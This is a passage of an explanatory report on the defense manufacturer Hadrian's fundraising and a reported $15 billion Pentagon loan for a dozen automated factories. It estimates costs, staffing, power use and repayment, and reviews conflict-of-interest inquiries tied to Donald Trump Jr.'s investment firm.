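### What is the money for?

In January 2026, Hadrian said it would spend the new capital on more factories, worker training, automation and AI tools. The stated uses of the Series D are similar but also include research and new kinds of production. The Next Web reported that Power wanted to expand the workforce to 2,000 and, by December, to have teams in Australia, Asia and Europe to make parts for NATO.

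The Next Web also reports that the equity won't pay for building the factories, because Hadrian was arranging separate credit for that. This is hard to reconcile with Hadrian's commitment to provide more than $1.5 billion of private capital for its three Navy plants, alongside the Navy's $900 million. The $360 million facility would cover less than a quarter of Hadrian's share, even if all of it went to those plants and none to Mesa.

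The full Series D and credit facility would together give Hadrian $1.73 billion. Spending $1.5 billion on the Navy plants would leave $230 million, enough to pay 2,000 employees for less than a year at $120,000 each, including benefits. Hadrian doesn't have to spend all of this at once, and it has some revenue and perhaps some cash left from earlier rounds. But it will probably need to borrow or raise a lot more just to finish the plants it has already promised.

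## What would a dozen more factories involve, and who would pay?

The Pentagon is considering lending Hadrian $15 billion to build a dozen automated factories, ProPublica reported on November 24, 2026. Hadrian has raised roughly $2 billion since its founding, according to TechFinitive's *Hadrian raises $1.37bn to accelerate automated US factories*, so the loan would be about seven and a half times that total. The Pentagon disputes the $15 billion figure and says the talks are at an early stage. As of December 5, it does not appear to have announced a decision.

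### From a few factories to more than 50

Hadrian says it wants to build 10 to 20 large factories, and eventually more than 50. Its plans in August 2026 were more modest and included production lines for munitions and autonomous systems such as drones, the Los Angeles headquarters, and an engineering hub in San Francisco. Faisal (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian*, mentions a planned million-square-foot research plant in the Bay Area, which may be the same project as the hub. Hadrian also still has to build two of its three plants for the Navy, and the Army's factory in Texas.

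The dozen factories appear in Pentagon documents that ProPublica reviewed. Hadrian would build them with other defense companies, and possibly commercial ones, to make more munitions, drones and other equipment. Dewey adds submarine components to the list. The locations, floor areas and opening dates are not public, and it is unclear whether the dozen includes the two unbuilt Navy plants.

It is also unclear whether the factories would relieve the munitions shortages caused by the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Manufacturing Today points out that defense shortages can begin among lower-tier suppliers with too little machining capacity, tooling or qualified labor. Hadrian could help with those problems. But a missile also needs a rocket motor, explosives and electronics, and if motors are the scarce item, making more housings won't increase missile production.

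### How far does $15 billion go?

Split equally among a dozen factories, $15 billion is $1.25 billion each, about six times the $200 million cost of the Mesa factory. Cherokee is harder to compare because the $2.4 billion probably covers all three Navy plants. If so, those plants average $800 million, and each of the dozen would cost about 56% more than that.

The loan might also cover only part of the cost. Morgan Stanley offered to lend 75% of the cost of the Mesa factory. On the same terms, a $15 billion loan would support a $20 billion program, and Hadrian and its partners would have to find the other $5 billion, which is two and a half times as much as Hadrian has ever raised.

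At Mesa's cost per square foot, $15 billion would fit out nearly 22 million square feet, more than seven times the space Hadrian has now. The total could be smaller if the new factories contain more expensive equipment, such as machines for assembling and testing whole weapons.

### How many people would the factories need?

Hadrian expects about 350 jobs at Mesa, and the Navy expects up to 1,000 at Cherokee. At those staffing levels, a dozen factories would need 4,200 to 12,000 workers. But the new factories would each cost more than either of those plants, so the last column of this table shows how many jobs $15 billion would create at the same cost per job.

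| Model | Cost per factory | Jobs per factory | Jobs at 12 such factories | Jobs from $15 billion at the same cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa | $200 million | 350 | 4,200 | 26,250 |
| Cherokee | $800 million (average of the three Navy plants) | 1,000 | 12,000 | 18,750 |

So either the new factories would be much more automated than the existing ones, or 12,000 workers is too low an estimate.

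Even the lower figures would be hard to reach quickly. Manufacturing Dive reported that Hadrian plans to grow from 700 employees to 2,000 within a year, which means adding 1,300 people. At that pace, adding 4,200 workers would take more than three years, and adding 12,000 would take more than nine. Hadrian would also have to replace workers who leave. If a fifth of 12,000 workers left each year, it would need to hire 2,400 replacements a year.

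Hadrian would also need about 600 trainers for 2,400 new technicians a year, based on its 2025 ratio of about one to four. Better software might reduce that number, and factories in different regions could recruit from separate labor markets. Experienced programmers and engineers would be harder to find, and Hadrian needs them to simplify each new process before beginners can do it. The Pentagon staff who doubted that Hadrian could expand and hire fast enough had reasonable concerns.

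### Machines and electricity

The dozen factories would have about 10,000 machine tools, according to a rough estimate that uses invented prices. It assumes that half of each factory's $1.25 billion buys machining cells at $750,000 each, with $500,000 going to the machine tool and the rest to robots and storage. That comes to about 830 machines per factory.

The machine tools alone would cost $5 billion, roughly what all American manufacturers spend on new metalworking machinery in a year. Hermle, Hadrian's German supplier, sells around €500 million of equipment and services a year, and a single factory's order would equal most of that. Hadrian could spread its orders over several years. Buying from several companies would be faster, but Hadrian would lose some of the benefit of identical machines.

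If each machine draws 20 kilowatts while cutting, 830 of them need about 17 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 14,000 American homes. Air conditioning would add to this, since precise measurement needs a steady temperature. A foundry that melts metal with electricity could need far more. These loads are normal for heavy industry, but a utility can take a year or more to build a new substation. An old industrial building such as the Cherokee railcar works may already have a suitable power connection.

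### How long would it take, and who would buy the parts?

Each factory would then have to qualify its parts. Suppose Hadrian starts one factory every three months and each takes 18 to 24 months to reach full-rate production, as the Navy estimates for Cherokee. The twelfth would start 33 months after the first, so the whole program would take 51 to 57 months, or more than four years, even if every factory kept to its schedule. In the year after July 2025, Hadrian opened two factories, in Mesa and Cherokee, and neither is known to have reached full rate yet.

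Starting all twelve factories at once would save time, but engineers might have to fix the same fault, such as one in the welding process, twelve times. If the factories were built one at a time, engineers could fix the fault in the first before building the second.

The factories also need enough orders to repay the loan. The real terms are unknown, but if Hadrian borrowed $15 billion at 6% and repaid it in equal yearly amounts over 15 years, each payment would be

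15 × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) ≈ 1.54

or $1.54 billion. Lenders usually want a borrower to earn more than it owes, in case of a bad year. With a cushion of 30%, Hadrian would need about $2 billion a year in EBITDA.

| EBITDA margin | Revenue needed each year | Multiple of Hadrian's estimated 2026 revenue ($144 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $8 billion | 56 |
| 40% | $5 billion | 35 |

The 2026 figure is only the rough estimate from staff numbers. Still, $8 billion is about 18% of the combined receipts of all US machine shops. The factories could reach that revenue more easily if they made complete drones or missiles, because the price of a finished weapon includes a lot of purchased material. But that material would also reduce the profit margin, which would raise the revenue target.

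Firm orders matter more than the number of factories, because Hadrian has to make its loan payments whether or not orders arrive. A lender could reasonably insist that customers commit to minimum purchases before construction starts. A prime contractor's announcement that it wants more parts would not be enough.

### What kind of loan would it be?

The lender would be the Office of Strategic Capital (OSC), a Pentagon office that lends to companies it considers important to national security. The Biden administration created it to draw private money into technologies the military needs and to reduce dependence on rival countries' supply chains. Congress later let it make direct loans and guarantee loans from others, Dewey reports. A guarantee means the government covers some or all of the loss if the borrower can't repay.

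A loan differs from the Navy's support for new submarine-parts plants. The Anduril figures below come from ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026).

| Project | Total cost | Government money | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadrian's three Navy plants | $2.4 billion | $900 million | Contract payments as the project meets its milestones |
| Anduril's Baltimore plant | $6.6 billion | $2.9 billion | Navy support; detailed terms not public |
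| The reported dozen factories | At least $15 billion | Up to $15 billion | Loan, with interest |

Hadrian would have to repay the loan, whereas the Navy does not expect it to pay back the $900 million. But the loan could expose the government to a much larger loss. In the Navy deal, private investors provide more than 60% of the money and pay first. If the OSC financed the whole cost of the dozen factories, no private money would absorb the first losses.

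The OSC's director would have to approve the loan, according to HedgeCo's *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* (2026). Several of the office's recent deals are conditional agreements, in which the borrower gets the money only after meeting requirements that might include raising more equity or signing up customers. For a program this large, the OSC could also release the money in stages. It might pay for three factories, then wait until they reach full-rate production before paying for three more.

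To lend $15 billion, the OSC would need to budget only for the loan's expected long-term cost to the government, after counting repayments. Under a 1990 law on federal credit, it would borrow the rest from the Treasury. An expected loss of 10% of the loan's value would require $1.5 billion in the budget, while an expected loss of 2% would require $300 million. An optimistic forecast therefore makes a risky loan look cheap, and losses are especially hard to forecast for a company that has not yet reported any finished parts from its newest factory.

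Federal lenders usually base their interest rates on what the Treasury pays to borrow, which is lower than almost any company can get. Hadrian's rate is not public. Each percentage point on $15 billion is $150 million a year, so a loan at 6% instead of a commercial rate of 9% would save Hadrian $450 million in the first year, which is a subsidy even if Hadrian repays the loan in full.

The government can ask for a stake in a company in return for a loan. When the OSC agreed to lend $450 million to the drone maker Neros, the Pentagon also took a stake, so taxpayers will gain if Neros does well. It is not known whether the OSC has discussed a stake in Hadrian.

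**Security.** A lender normally has a claim on the borrower's buildings and machines, but selling 10,000 machines at once would drive down the price, even if they were standard machine tools. If Hadrian defaulted after spending the whole loan and the government recovered 40%, taxpayers would lose $9 billion, more than investors thought the entire company was worth in August 2026. The agreement would also have to settle whether the OSC or Hadrian's banks get paid first.

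**The limit on military borrowers.** Congress prohibited the OSC from lending to companies whose products have solely military uses. Hadrian can probably meet that requirement, because only about half of its business was defense in 2024 and a machine that cuts a missile fitting can also cut a part for a commercial satellite. Bringing commercial manufacturers into the program would strengthen its case. A dozen factories devoted to munitions, drones and submarines would still seem far from what Congress intended. Dewey reports that the office has recently made more deals with companies that have little commercial business, including the drone makers Neros and Performance Drone Works.

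### How does it compare with Wolfspeed?

The loan to Hadrian would be ten times the size of the largest earlier deal in the OSC's recent burst of lending, a $1.5 billion conditional agreement with Wolfspeed, which makes silicon carbide chips. Dewey lists six of the office's deals, with Wolfspeed, Performance Drone Works, Vulcan Elements, Phoenix Tailings, Neros and MP Materials, which total $4.04 billion. Hadrian could borrow nearly four times that amount.

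Wolfspeed is also a more obvious fit for the office. Carmakers buy its chips for electric vehicles, so it could repay a loan partly from sales unrelated to the Pentagon.

A preliminary deal with Hadrian would be weak evidence that the factories would ever open. In October 2024, the Commerce Department reached a preliminary agreement to give Wolfspeed up to $750 million, but the company filed for bankruptcy the following June without having received the grant.

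A Pentagon spokesperson said the size of the Hadrian loan under discussion was not extraordinary, because the department had agreed to other multibillion-dollar deals that it had not yet announced (Kimmins, 2026, *Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm*). Outsiders cannot check that comparison until the Pentagon publishes those deals.

### One company or a consortium?

Hadrian said ProPublica's report mischaracterized the talks. According to Faisal, the company said the proposal involved a consortium of manufacturers from across American industry instead of a single borrower. ProPublica had also described a partnership with other companies, so the accounts may differ mainly on who would receive and owe the money.

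The government's risk depends on who is responsible for repaying the loans. Suppose Hadrian and four partners each borrow $3 billion and are responsible only for their own loans. If Hadrian fails, the government could lose at most $3 billion plus unpaid interest, and the other factories could continue. If Hadrian instead borrows all $15 billion and pays the partners to work for it, repayment of the whole loan depends on Hadrian. Taxpayers would be best protected if each company promised to cover the others' debts, but a large, healthy company would be reluctant to guarantee a startup's debt.

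Hadrian does not appear to have named any of the other manufacturers. The Pentagon has disputed the $15 billion figure but, as far as is known, has not given another. Until Hadrian or the Pentagon says more, the estimates here for a $15 billion program are best read as a high-end scenario for Hadrian itself.

### Would the government be repaying its own loan?

Former Defense Department officials told ProPublica that the deal could conflict with long-standing guidance on protecting taxpayers' money. The government would lend Hadrian the money to expand, then presumably give it contracts, and Hadrian could repay the loan with income from those contracts.

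The Pentagon would also get parts, so the arrangement is less circular than it sounds. Any military supplier with a bank loan repays it partly with what the government pays for its products. The arrangement can work well if the parts are good, the price is fair and the military needs them.

Unlike a bank, the Pentagon would be both the factories' lender and their customer, which becomes a problem if it wants to buy less. Suppose one of the dozen factories owes about $129 million a year, its share of the payments calculated above, and the Pentagon decides it needs only half as many of the missiles that use the factory's parts. It can keep ordering parts it doesn't need, or cut the order and risk a default on $1.25 billion of debt.

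Competitors could suffer too. If another shop offers the same fitting for 10% less, an official who knows about the loan may hesitate to switch from Hadrian. The usual safeguards are to separate the people who make loans from those who buy weapons, and to make every supplier bid. These may not help much if Hadrian becomes so large that the military can't do without it.

There is a reasonable argument for lending anyway. Private investors are reluctant to pay for weapons factories that may stand idle in peacetime, since only the government can promise enough orders to fill them. But the military may need that spare capacity badly in a war. In the Second World War, a federal agency called the Defense Plant Corporation paid for factories and leased them to manufacturers, so the government still owned the plant if a manufacturer performed badly. A loan leaves Hadrian's shareholders with most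 of the gains if the factories succeed, so the lender needs stronger protection in case they don't.

### What is the concern about Donald Trump Jr.?

Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, is a partner at 1789 Capital, which owns a stake in Hadrian. A cheap federal loan to Hadrian could make that stake more valuable, even though none of the money would go directly to investors. If the loan increased Hadrian's value by $2 billion, for example, a 2% stake would gain $40 million.

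The Pentagon said that "outside affiliations, investors, or political connections play absolutely no role" in its funding decisions, Kimmins reports. 1789 Capital said it does not get involved when companies it invests in seek government contracts. Trump Jr.'s lawyer, Alan Garten, said his client had no part in Hadrian being considered for any contract or in the company's operations.

These denials have not ended the matter, partly because of an earlier deal. Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker that 1789 Capital also backs, got a $620 million loan commitment from the OSC. ProPublica found that Peter Navarro, a White House adviser and friend of Trump Jr., had requested the loan. A Pentagon official said it was the only deal then under consideration that a top presidential aide had initiated. The Pentagon said that Trump Jr. played no role, and Vulcan's founder denied receiving any political favor.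 No similar request on Hadrian's behalf appears to have become public, so the Vulcan case is a reason to investigate but not evidence that the same thing happened again.

Hadrian is one of several defense companies backed by the president's sons. ABC News calculated in October 2026 that these companies had more than $6 billion in active or promised government contracts awarded since the sons invested. The total includes Anduril, in which 1789 Capital invested in June 2025. Anduril had been winning federal contracts since 2019, though, so the total does not show how much work these companies would have won without the connection.

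### What are the auditors and Congress looking for?

On November 20, four days before the loan became public, the Pentagon's inspector general announced an audit of the department's awards. Democratic lawmakers had been asking for an investigation for months. They had identified $3.2 billion in awards to companies linked to the president's sons (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks*, 2026).

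The auditors will check the department's controls against improper influence and how it protects nonpublic information. They plan to sample contracts, loans and equity investments, giving priority to the largest, according to the announcement that Dewey quotes. Hadrian's $900 million Navy contract is an obvious candidate, but the inspector general has not said which awards are in the sample. The $15 billion loan is less likely to be included unless the Pentagon approves it during the audit.

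Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, is running a separate inquiry, which he opened in August. On November 23, he wrote to Hadrian and three other companies backed by 1789 Capital: the vaping company Juul, the prediction market Polymarket and the online gun seller GrabAGun. He asked each for two years of communications with the firm, as Swenson (2026) reported in *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm*. The committee's Democrats called the government's actions "suspiciously well-timed" in the title of their announcement, *Ranking Member Raskin Demands Records From Four Companies* (2026).

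Raskin wants to know whether Trump Jr. used inside information to bring about government decisions or to anticipate them. In the first case, the investor helps Hadrian win a contract. In the second, Hadrian wins it fairly, but the investor hears about it early and buys shares before the price rises. An investor in a private company can legitimately learn about contract talks from the company, but a tip from a government official would be much more serious.

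Raskin's case about Hadrian so far rests on timing. The company took money from 1789 Capital in 2025 and won nearly $1 billion in Navy and Army contracts in March 2026, which Raskin described as its first federal contracts. But Power said in August 2024, before Trump Jr. joined 1789 Capital, that Hadrian was already working with the Defense Department on production lines. Venture investors also look for companies that are about to win large contracts, so a contract would often follow an investment even without wrongdoing. The messages Raskin has asked for would be much better evidence than the timing.

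Raskin may not get them soon. On November 20, the administration issued an executive order directing federal contractors to consult it about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Raskin called the order "blatantly unlawful". As a contractor, Hadrian could face conflicting demands from the committee and its largest potential lender. 1789 Capital's lawyer, Bill Burck, said that Raskin had the facts wrong and had never replied to a letter the firm sent in September.

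Raskin is due to become the committee's chairman in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, and could then try to force the companies to hand over records. The loan was still only a possibility on November 30, when Defense One republished the original investigation as *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan* (Faturechi and Davis, 2026). If the OSC signs an agreement before January, the new Congress will be examining a commitment, which is usually harder to change than a proposal.
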